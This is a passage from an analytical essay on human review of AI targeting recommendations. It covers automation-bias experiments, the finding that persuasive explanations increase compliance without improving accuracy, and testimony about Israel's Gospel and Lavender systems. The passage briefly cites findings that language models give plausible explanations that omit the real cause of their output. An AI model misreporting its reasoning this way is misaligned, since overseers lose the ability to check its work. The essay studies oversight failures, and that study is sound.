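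A claim that a man belongs to an armed group is hard to check because a photograph cannot show membership. Even if he is carrying a rifle, he may be a police officer or a hunter. Phone records show how often two phones were in contact, but Holland Michel points out that inferring an organisational link from them means making assumptions about what the calls mean and assuming that each phone has only one user. The calls may be between brothers, for example. He cites the American Skynet program, which rated a well-known journalist as more likely to belong to Al Qaeda than many actual members. The journalist's work took him to places and people that the program treated as suspicious.

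Sometimes there is separate evidence that a nominated man is a member, such as a captured list that names him or an informant who knows what he does. But there may be no evidence beyond the records the system has already used. In that case, officers can't confirm the score by looking at his photograph, and a faithful explanation would only show which records produced it. The nomination is still unchecked, even if three officers have read the file.

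Reading the file may be a weak check because it contains only what the system selected. Suppose the driver's phone made 400 stops in a month, and the system presents the 12 that were near watched addresses. All 12 are real, and together they look damning. But if 3 per cent of any delivery driver's stops fall near such addresses by chance, an innocent driver would also have 12. The file leaves out the other 388 stops, which would show his customers and the fish market.

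Probability makes the point more exactly. Evidence separates members from non-members only if it would look different for the two groups:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if he is a member ÷ chance if he is not)

Suppose half the men whom the system flags are members, so the odds begin at 1 to 1. Because the software collects the most suspicious records for everyone it flags, the file looks convincing for 98 per cent of the members and 95 per cent of the others. A convincing file then multiplies the odds by only 1.03, and the probability of membership rises from 50 per cent to about 51. An informant who names 60 per cent of members and wrongly names 5 per cent of the others would multiply the odds by 12, taking the probability to 92 per cent. (All these figures are hypothetical.)

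As with the two informants in the earlier example, this holds only if the report is not based on the system's list of flagged men, which it is supposed to confirm. Holland Michel describes a related loop in which biased targeting data feeds later predictions and the bias grows.

In its comments on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC asks for systems whose output users can check against another source. It thinks that relying on a single system's output would probably not satisfy the duty to assess the available information. Holland Michel imagines a series of strikes, all recommended by software, that harm no civilians. He argues that if nobody in the chain of command understood the software well enough, the absence of civilian harm alone would not prove that they had met their legal obligations.

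This seems right about a force that trusted the record instead of examining each target. It is less persuasive against one that checked every target independently but could not explain the network. A good record can help a commander decide where to use limited checking time, but it covers only past cases and can't rule out that the next target is the journalist.

Independent checks test the nominations that arrive, one at a time, and reveal little about why so many come from one district or none from another. Someone with access to the model and its data has to look for such patterns, so the developers and testers still need to understand more than the reviewer does.

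### Human judgment is opaque too

People are also poor at explaining how they reach decisions. Kovite, an Army reserve lawyer and legal adviser at the American Red Cross, makes this objection in *I, Black Box* (2019). In one experiment she describes, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They attributed the choice to the box or their mothers' habits and never mentioned the words. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the researcher sometimes then showed them the wrong photograph. They noticed only 25 per cent of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

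Kovite gives an example of the same weakness in war. In 2011, US soldiers in Afghanistan called in an attack on a group of girls cutting grass, having mistaken them for men building a fighting position. The soldiers had been attacked in that area every day of the previous week, which probably made danger seem more likely and the girls' sickles look more like weapons. Kovite argues that if explainable AI succeeds, its decisions might be easier to inspect and correct than human ones.

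Her evidence is a good reason not to treat an officer's explanation as an accurate record of his thinking. She also suggests that a well-designed algorithm could have detected other signs and identified the girls correctly, but she offers no test of one. The 2025 experiments found that language models, much like the people she describes, can give a plausible reason that leaves out the real influence.

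If a soldier claims to have seen a rifle, his commander can ask where he stood, compare his answer with the video and send him to look again. The answer is useful if it leads to something the commander can check, even if it does not accurately describe how the soldier reached his conclusion. Questioning can also fail. In Kovite's account of the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, an airman asked whether the people outside might be civilians, and the man on the ground only repeated that the Taliban held the compound. Unlike a person, a model can be tested on the same case a thousand times, with one input changed each time, without fatigue or earlier answers affecting the results. This helps only if somebody has the access and time to run the tests.

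Unlike a commander, software also cannot answer for an attack. Wood and Rebera argue that a machine can take over the functional part of a person's role but never the responsibility that goes with it. This explains why a person must make the decision, but being responsible does not make that person's judgment more accurate, and it can be unfair if the force blames a reviewer for an error she had no means of finding.

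The scale of a repeated error may matter most in practice. Suppose 1,000 delivery drivers work in a region and 20 analysts divide the cases equally. If one analyst mistakes night deliveries for courier runs, she wrongly flags up to 50 people, and her colleagues may notice. A model with the same misconception can flag all 1,000 in an afternoon, and its consistency across those cases is no evidence that it is right. Analysts can share a mistake too, especially if they had the same training or went through the same frightening week. Once someone finds the fault in a model, the developers may be able to correct it everywhere at once.

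### Practical judgment with opaque systems

Wood and Rebera accept that many systems will remain opaque and ask how a sensible person should use them. Their answer relies on practical judgment, the trained ability to see what matters in a situation when no rule covers it. An experienced officer may notice that a lawful target is bathing, or hesitate over something she cannot immediately name. Wood and Rebera think people can learn to judge a machine in a similar way, by becoming familiar with the conditions in which it does well or badly.

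They also treat judgment as a resource that runs down with fatigue, stress and the number of decisions. They therefore argue that, other things being equal, a commander should not deploy an opaque system. She should first look for a predictable program, a subordinate with time to spare or a chance to learn more about the system. She may use the opaque system when she expects that going without it would exhaust the judgment she needs for critical decisions. Even then, she might limit it to a narrow task, such as intercepting incoming missiles. They conclude that she delegated too much if she finishes the day with plenty of judgment left.

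The default is sensible, and it would rule out using opaque software merely because it is available. The end-of-day test is harder to accept. Nominations arrive in bursts, as the queueing example showed, so a commander who plans to finish the day with almost nothing left has no reserve if many arrive that evening. The exception also applies when she is overloaded and least able to check what the system produces.

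Wood compares working with a sophisticated system to handling an animal, whose handler learns to read its behaviour without being able to explain its brain. But a handler whose dog signals explosives usually finds out soon afterwards whether there were any, while a reviewer who approves an attack on a supposed courier may never learn whether he was one. She can therefore work with the system for a year and become confident without getting better at spotting its mistakes. If the developers retrain the model every few weeks, what she has learned about its behaviour may also stop being true.

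## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

An armed force often cannot tell from its own records how many wrong nominations its reviewers caught, because the truth about a target may never come out. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting tasks to which they know the answers. They can then deliberately give participants wrong advice and count how often the participants follow it.

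Few experiments have tested whether military participants catch a machine's errors. Others measured something easier to measure, such as whether officers approved a strike or said they trusted a system. Those results are useful, but they are weaker evidence about catching errors than they might seem.

### Cadets, civilians and misidentified aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university. A course director had invited 529 cadets, and the little under half who took part received a tiny amount of course credit. The civilians came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

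Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice aircraft, with feedback and no time limit, they classified ten more. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and part of the picture was obscured. After each answer, they usually saw a message giving the opinion of an AI or a human analyst, and they could keep or change their answer. The message described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. Whether the advice was right was random, so about half of it was wrong.

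To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues counted how often someone switched to a wrong answer because the AI had recommended it. They used only the five easier aircraft, which participants could check by eye against a guide. Cadets made this mistake in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

Both percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could be misled. Kahn and colleagues also ran a statistical model on only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it. It predicted that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. These rates are about double the others because they exclude roughly half the trials. For the cadets, 20 mistakes in 258 trials would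 be 7.8 per cent, close to the model's figure.

Even the higher rates include people whose first answer was wrong and so matched the bad advice before they saw it. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the timed trials were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about 11 per cent of their correct answers and the public about 35 per cent. These are rough estimates, since people probably did worse against the clock.

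The public scored 52 per cent in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce, which also makes its mistakes harder to interpret. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer his own answer to that of an adviser who may know more, so some of the switching may have been a sensible response to being bad at the task. The cadets' advantage remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice aircraft give only a crude measure of skill.

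Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. By their count, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures are hard to accept as a measure of aversion, because the AI gave the cadets correct advice in only about 258 of the 516 trials. Rejecting it in 229 trials would mean that cadets turned down good advice almost nine times in ten, on a task most of them could do fairly well unaided.

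More likely, the 229 include cadets who were right from the start, saw that the AI agreed and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in a first answer. The 45 per cent is therefore weak evidence that people distrust good advice, and comparing it with the 3.9 per cent is misleading.

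It is also uncertain why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were all at one American academy, 72 per cent of them were men (against 43 per cent of the public), and more of them studied science or engineering. The public was also surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, because recognising a wing tip requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the spread of AI tools between the two surveys. In their model, neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that teaching people about AI made the difference.

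The cadets did respond to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when it was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and relying more on a tested system would usually be sensible outside the laboratory. In this experiment, however, both advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were relying on an unfounded assurance. An officer who hears that a system has passed its tests, but never sees the results, could make the same mistake.

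Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group. Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

### Approving a strike on a machine's advice

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came closer to real targeting. They built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a planned experimental survey in which participants assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts about a target.

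*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and gives no figure for the size of the gap. He writes that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), claims only that explanatory features reduced the aversion to AI.

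Shereshevsky presents the study as a challenge to legal scholars who assume that people will approve whatever a machine recommends without question. He is right that many of them have made this claim without testing it. The study's 2,015 serving or former soldiers were warier of the machine than of their colleagues, which is good evidence against a general deference to machines.

An approval rate alone cannot show algorithm aversion. If the real system makes more mistakes than intelligence officers do, people should approve fewer of its nominations. If the two are equally accurate, participants may have trusted the machine too little or the officers too much.

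The comparison with human advice also does not reveal failings that apply to both. Suppose a commander approves 95 of 100 targets nominated by software and 98 of 100 nominated by intelligence officers. A study that compares the two rates would find an aversion to software, but she may barely be reading either set of nominations and might still approve most of the software's errors.

The extra caution about collateral damage is encouraging, since a mistake in such a strike can kill many people. But that caution depends on a correct damage estimate. If the folder wrongly describes a business as a rocket store, as at the cold-storage warehouse, a commander who is careful only when the expected harm is high would see a low figure and be less careful.

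### Labels that made no difference

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether the labels that image-recognition software adds to video help soldiers decide when to shoot. In 2024 they recruited 81 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled weapon, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds.

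In one set of clips, a stranger in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin and approached a soldier while carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The participants' orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and they fired by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse. Some clips had correct labels of the kind image-recognition software produces, some had incorrect labels and some had none.

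Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether participants decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues think participants relied on their own eyes, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong.

In the cabin clips, participants were far less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera rather than a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no choices, they imply that about 93 per cent of decisions were correct for the rifle and only 29 per cent for the camera in the sharper footage, averaging over the other conditions. The correct decision in the camera clips was to hold fire, so a wrong decision meant shooting someone who posed no threat. A correct label apparently did not help participants decide.

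The study was small, so it does not rule out an effect. For the sharper cabin clips, correct labels could, within the margin of error, have raised the odds of a good decision by about half or cut them by about a third, relative to the average clip. The warning may also have influenced people more than the labels did. If so, training that teaches soldiers only that AI makes mistakes might lead them to ignore it, and they would avoid its errors but lose its help. It would be more useful for them to know when it tends to be wrong, for example in poor light or with objects of a certain shape.

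### What officers say they trust

These participants were mostly young and had never run a targeting cell. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more experienced group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of imaginary systems so that the effect of each feature can be estimated separately. The officers read about AI that the US Army was using in a large war against a comparable opponent, and rated their trust in each version on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

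Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, but 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell furthest, to 0.47, when a system caused the highest number of civilian deaths in the survey. Officers also trusted AI more when international rules governed its use, but an adversary's adoption of the same technology made little difference.

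Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The officers did not express blind faith, and their priorities seem sensible. But they saw figures in the survey for how precise each system was and how many civilians it had killed, and a reviewer at the target step usually has neither. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent for strike systems that had no human to hold accountable. That standard is useful only if somebody has measured the accuracy properly. The US Air Force system would have come close to meeting it with its supposed accuracy of 90 per cent, but its actual accuracy was far lower.

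The survey also recorded what officers said about trust in general, but catching errors depends on what they do with a particular folder. An officer may sincerely tell a researcher that a human must always decide, then approve a weak nomination at the end of a long night. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis.

### When the machine is nearly always right

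Habit may matter as much as opinion in whether people catch a machine's errors. In a 2016 review of research on automation bias, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues quote the passage reporting this finding. A person who has seen a machine fail has a reason to keep checking it, but after hundreds of correct answers, checking can come to feel like a waste of time.

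Kahn and colleagues infer that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That goes slightly beyond the finding, which contrasts steady performance with variable performance. A better machine also need not lead to more mistakes overall. Suppose a force handles 1,000 nominations a day, of which 10 per cent are wrong, and wary reviewers catch 70 of those 100 errors, so 30 get through. A better system cuts the error rate to 2 per cent. The reviewers come to trust it and catch only 4 of the 20 errors, but 16 get through, compared with 30 before.

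The danger comes when the machine gets worse. If the fighting moves to another province and the error rate returns to 10 per cent, reviewers who still catch only a fifth of the errors will let 80 wrong nominations through each day. Reviewers are supposed to protect against exactly this, but they may have become less careful after months in which the machine performed well.

In its steady state, the better system also weakens the usual assurance that a person checks every target. The reviewers in this example used to stop 70 wrong nominations a day and now stop 4. Nearly all the safety now comes from the software, so the force has to know how accurate the software is and can no longer cite the reviewers' checks as a substitute for that knowledge.

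### Whether explanations help people find errors

An obvious response is to show reviewers more of the machine's reasoning. People who favour this often find the Israeli experiments encouraging, because the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanatory features reduced participants' aversion and led them to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But the rise in approvals alone does not show whether participants examined the sources and found that they supported the strike, which would be a good result, or approved because the screen looked more complete, which would be a bad one.

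Evidence from outside the military gives reason to worry. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology consultancy Okoone, describes an experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. In it, 228 evaluators screened nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition at MIT. Some worked unaided, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers compared everyone's decisions with those of four human experts.

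Evaluators agreed with the model 54 per cent of the time when they worked unaided and about 75 per cent of the time when they saw its recommendations. Seeing only the recommendation brought their decisions closer to the experts', but adding a rationale removed that improvement. When the model argued for rejecting a proposal, evaluators became more likely to reject ones that the experts would have kept. The researchers suggest that fluent prose gave people a feeling of understanding and made them less inclined to check for themselves.

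Screening business ideas differs from targeting in two ways that affect this result. Expert opinion about whether an idea is promising is a much less reliable standard than the contents of a warehouse, and the harmful effect appeared mainly when the model recommended rejection, which preserves the status quo, whereas a target nomination recommends an attack. The study does not establish that a written rationale would lead officers to approve bad strikes, but it does show that an explanation can make people more compliant without making them more accurate. A force that puts a language model's half-page rationale in every target folder would need to rule out this effect.

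Testing whether people catch a machine's errors requires separate counts for correct and incorrect nominations. The table shows a hypothetical test in which reviewers see 900 correct nominations and 100 incorrect ones under three conditions.

| What reviewers see | Correct ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Total approved | Wrong ones caught | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 720 | 40 | 760 | 60% | 1.1 |
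| Persuasive summary | 810 | 57 | 867 | 43% | 1.1 |
| Evidence they can check | 810 | 30 | 840 | 70% | 1.8 |

Adding either the persuasive summary or the evidence to the bare recommendation leads reviewers to approve more nominations overall and reject fewer good ones. However, they approve 17 more wrong nominations with the summary and 10 fewer with the evidence. Someone who measured only trust or approval would miss this difference, consider both additions a success, and might prefer the summary.

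The last column uses a measure from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say yes:

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong nominations rejected) − *z*(share of correct nominations rejected)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong nominations equally often has a *d′* of zero. Only the evidence raises *d′*; the persuasive summary leaves it at 1.1 because it makes reviewers more willing to approve every nomination without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

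Explanations seem to help in one study and harm in another, perhaps because some offer a persuasive argument and others offer evidence people can check, though no experiment here compares the two directly. For the warehouse analyst, "night-time deliveries raised the confidence to 87 per cent" is an argument. The date and location of each picture, the raw phone records and a list of what the system searched for and did not find would be evidence she could check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best ways to reduce automation bias encourage people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

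Okoone recommends having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, which is a simple way to encourage verification. Participants in the aircraft experiment looked at the picture and committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may be one reason they so seldom followed wrong advice. A reviewer who receives a target nomination, by contrast, starts from the machine's conclusion and has no earlier answer of her own to defend.

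### How real reviewing differs

The error rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent also come from a task that was unusually easy to check. Participants could compare the aircraft's wing and tail with a guide. Kahn and colleagues left the harder aircraft out of their main analysis because an obscured feature made this comparison impossible. Excluding them was a reasonable way to identify clear mistakes, but a score for membership in an armed group resembles the harder aircraft, since no feature in the picture can confirm whether the person is a member.

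A reviewer may also face hundreds of nominations in a shift, whereas the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian participants watched about four minutes of video. Sources in Israeli intelligence have described reviews of about 20 seconds. The cadets had less time than that for each aircraft, but they were comparing three shapes, while a reviewer has to judge who somebody is and whether the law permits an attack. A 12-minute survey also cannot show what happens when attention fades in the sixth hour or when a backlog grows.

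Half the advice was also wrong, far more than should be the case in a working system, which gave participants many chances to notice a mistake. Experimenters use high error rates because rare errors produce too little data. If only 1 per cent of the advice had been wrong, 236 cadets looking at ten aircraft each would have encountered about 24 errors between them. If they had missed five, the result would have been too uncertain to compare with another group's. Studying rare errors requires either very long sessions or planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in routine work. If reviewers grow less vigilant as errors become rarer, which the work reviewed by Lyell and Coiera makes plausible, the short experiments overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in a working system.

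These experiments also left out superiors. A captain who rejects a nomination may have to justify the decision to a colonel who wants more targets by morning, while a survey participant faces no such pressure. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation could write procedures that direct personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting mistakes would come from the people who wrote the procedures, and testing individuals one at a time would not reveal them. The researchers suggest experiments with whole teams.

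The effect of real consequences is harder to predict. Knowing that people will die might make a reviewer check more carefully than a student clicking on a screen would, but it could also make the machine's advice more attractive. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people escape some of the guilt for a decision by sharing it with a machine or with the commanders who authorised its use. Their participants had no guilt to escape, so the experiment could not show whether this happens.

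The experiments tested for errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, but could not properly measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. When the AI gave no advice in the aircraft task, participants moved straight on without a chance to reconsider. In targeting, if a clinic is missing from the no-strike list, no blue box appears on the map, and the reviewer may take that to mean the area is clear. The Australian clips without labels come closest to this, but because nothing on the screen was labelled, participants had no reason to treat a missing label as a sign of safety.

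## Testimony about Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems

Israeli intelligence officers who helped select targets in Gaza say their superiors demanded more targets, a pressure that the participants in these experiments did not face. The officers' accounts appeared in two articles in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 had killed about 1,200 people in Israel and the Israeli military had begun bombing Gaza. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services, and *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. Neither article names its sources.

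Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them also anonymous, for *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. She notes that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. That is a good reason for anonymity, but anonymity prevents outsiders from finding out where a witness worked or whether two publications interviewed the same person.

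### What the systems do

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends places to attack. According to Dwoskin, it combines hundreds of predictive algorithms, which search intercepted communications, satellite pictures and social media for tunnels, rockets and other military sites. One image program looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. A reviewer can check a picture for the fabric. But +972 Magazine's sources say that Gospel also recommends private homes where suspected militants live, and a picture of a house doesn't show whether a militant lives there.

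The officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people, from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on records of known members to identify people who resemble them. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often can raise a person's score. Separate software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerts targeting officers when a marked person enters his home.

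A source who worked with the data scientists said the training records also included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, Lavender may have learned partly to recognise people who work for the government.

### How fast target production rose

The best-known figures for Gospel come from Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, who told the Israeli newspaper Ynet in 2023 that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war "the machine" generated 100 a day. Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase, but Kochavi was evidently comparing a slow peacetime year, or one kind of target, with a wartime peak. By +972 Magazine's figures, the army struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken more than a century to prepare at 50 a year.

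Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, gives a more plausible comparison in AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow*. He says that Gospel produces around 200 targets in 7 to 10 days, while a team of 20 to 30 officers would need about 300 days. By his figures, Gospel is 30 to 43 times as fast. He adds that human teams usually run out of good targets in three or four weeks and then rely on weaker intelligence, whereas Gospel's 200th target is as good as its first. He was less enthusiastic when he spoke to Dwoskin, calling AI a game-changer for pace but not for quality.

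The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day. It began with a bank of targets that analysts had compiled over years and turned to Gospel when the bank ran low, so not all of the targets came from software.

### The claims about Lavender

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. B., a senior officer, said that this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold score the army set. The figure does not show how many of those people the army attacked. +972 Magazine had earlier reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If that estimate was right, at least 7,000 of the 37,000 belonged to Islamic Jihad or to neither group.

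The officers also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it was right in about 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the reasons for its selections or the raw intelligence.

The sample's 10 per cent error rate does not establish that 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. The army moved the threshold, and B. said that broader settings brought in police officers and civil defence staff. +972 Magazine describes the test in one place as measuring affiliation with Hamas and in another as measuring membership of its military wing. A civil defence worker might count as correct under the first description but not the second. B. also said that most mistakes occurred when a suspect had given his phone to a son, a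 brother or a stranger. The checkers would have detected these mistakes only if they found out who was holding the phone.

The figure of 20 seconds comes from B. alone. He said he spent about that long on each target, often listening to a voice, to make sure the person was male. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. Any man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass this check. B. added that a strike still depended on an assessment of the likely harm to civilians.

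Two officers said that the army allowed a fixed number of civilian deaths for each junior militant, 15 according to one and 20 according to the other. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) supports their account. It draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped select and vet targets, according to Country News. It describes an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement, The Forward reports, but maintained that it had acted lawfully throughout.

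| Claim | Who makes it | The Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Production rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day | Kochavi, on the record | The claim is its own former chief's |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | Denies that such a kill list exists |
| About 10% of a sample were wrong | Unnamed officers, recalling an internal test | Gives no error rate |
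| A review took about 20 seconds | One unnamed senior officer | Analysts must examine every target independently |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two unnamed officers, with similar testimony to the New York Times | Changed its rules, but assesses each strike individually |

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian, which published a parallel report on the officers' testimony, that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one.

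The denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that an Israeli commander gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides in which "Col. Yoav", head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, described software that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. He did not call the software Lavender, so he may have meant another program. But three people told Dwoskin that Lavender gives each person a score.

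The army also says that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. This does not contradict the officers, who complain that the army treated unconfirmed suspects as confirmed operatives. As UPI (2024) points out, Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed members is in effect a list of potential targets.

A longer statement by the IDF (2024), *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, describes the procedure. Gospel suggests objects an analyst might investigate. The analyst examines the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander weighs the civilian harm expected from that attack before deciding whether to strike. Neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for a target.

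The army is describing its rules, and the officers are describing what people did. Both accounts could be accurate if the army relaxed or ignored its procedure in the first weeks of the war. But they conflict over civilian harm. The army denies that it approved strikes by category, while the officers remember fixed allowances.

The required examination may also be weaker than it sounds. For Gospel, the IDF asks analysts to assess a suggestion in light of the sources behind it, and to use additional sources "to the extent" that they are relevant. An analyst could follow this rule by rereading the intercepts that produced the suggestion and reaching her own conclusion, without consulting any independent evidence.

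### Why reviewers approved so quickly

Reviewers may approve a target nomination in seconds because they cannot understand it, because they have no time to check it, or because their superiors have told them to accept it. Accounts of Lavender often treat these as one problem, but a better on-screen explanation would help only with the first, and extra staff would help mainly with the second.

There is little evidence that analysts could not understand the output. The officers told +972 Magazine that nobody required them to find out why Lavender had marked someone, which does not mean they couldn't. According to Dwoskin, an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, though perhaps not how the model had weighed that information. Senior commanders were worse off because the intelligence reports they received did not distinguish between findings from algorithms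 and findings from human sources. One former official doubted that even the people writing the reports knew the difference. This problem has little to do with neural networks, and labeling each finding with its source would have fixed it.

One soldier in the same investigation described a fully transparent calculation. His unit had to estimate how many civilians remained around some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the screen showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier saw that this missed children who had no phone and anyone whose phone had no power. In a district of 400 people, for example, 100 phones would give 25 per cent, but if only half of those still there had a working phone, 200 people remained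 and the true figure was 50 per cent. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

There is more evidence that staff were short of time. A source from the army's target centre told +972 Magazine that staff worked as if in a factory, could not "delve deep into the target", and felt that superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. Another officer defended spending little time on junior militants, saying that in war there was no time to investigate everyone. Dwoskin reports that vetting a nomination from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours, so a 20-second check was not standard everywhere.

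However, B.'s own figures are hard to explain by a lack of time alone. He said he handled dozens of targets a day at 20 seconds each. Sixty would have taken him 20 minutes. Dwoskin puts the staff of the target centre at about 300 soldiers, working round the clock. If 100 were on duty at any moment and did nothing but vet names, they had 2,400 hours a day, enough to spend half an hour on each of 37,000 people in about eight days. They had other work, including Gospel's nominations, and half an hour may not be enough to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group. Even so, somebody decided that the available hours were better spent on other work than on checking these names.

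Most of the testimony about Lavender seems to attribute the limited checking to instructions. The officers say that their superiors permitted them to adopt the lists, that they had to treat a marked name more or less as an order, and that the protocol required them to check only whether the person was male. An analyst with more time and a perfect explanation of the score would still have met that requirement by listening to the person's voice. Two people told Dwoskin that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to corroborate a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. Sometimes soldiers attacked with none. One witness blamed poor training for some of those cases, so not every missing check resulted from an order.

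Instruction and trust are hard to separate because some officers agreed with their instructions. B. said he trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Whether this was automation bias depends on how accurate Lavender was, which B. could judge from little more than the sample and his experience of the early checks. Mimran describes a milder pressure, in which officers have to justify departing from the system but not following it. The Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments were warier of AI than of human analysts, but officers who are wary of AI may still follow the protocol.

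### When the orders changed

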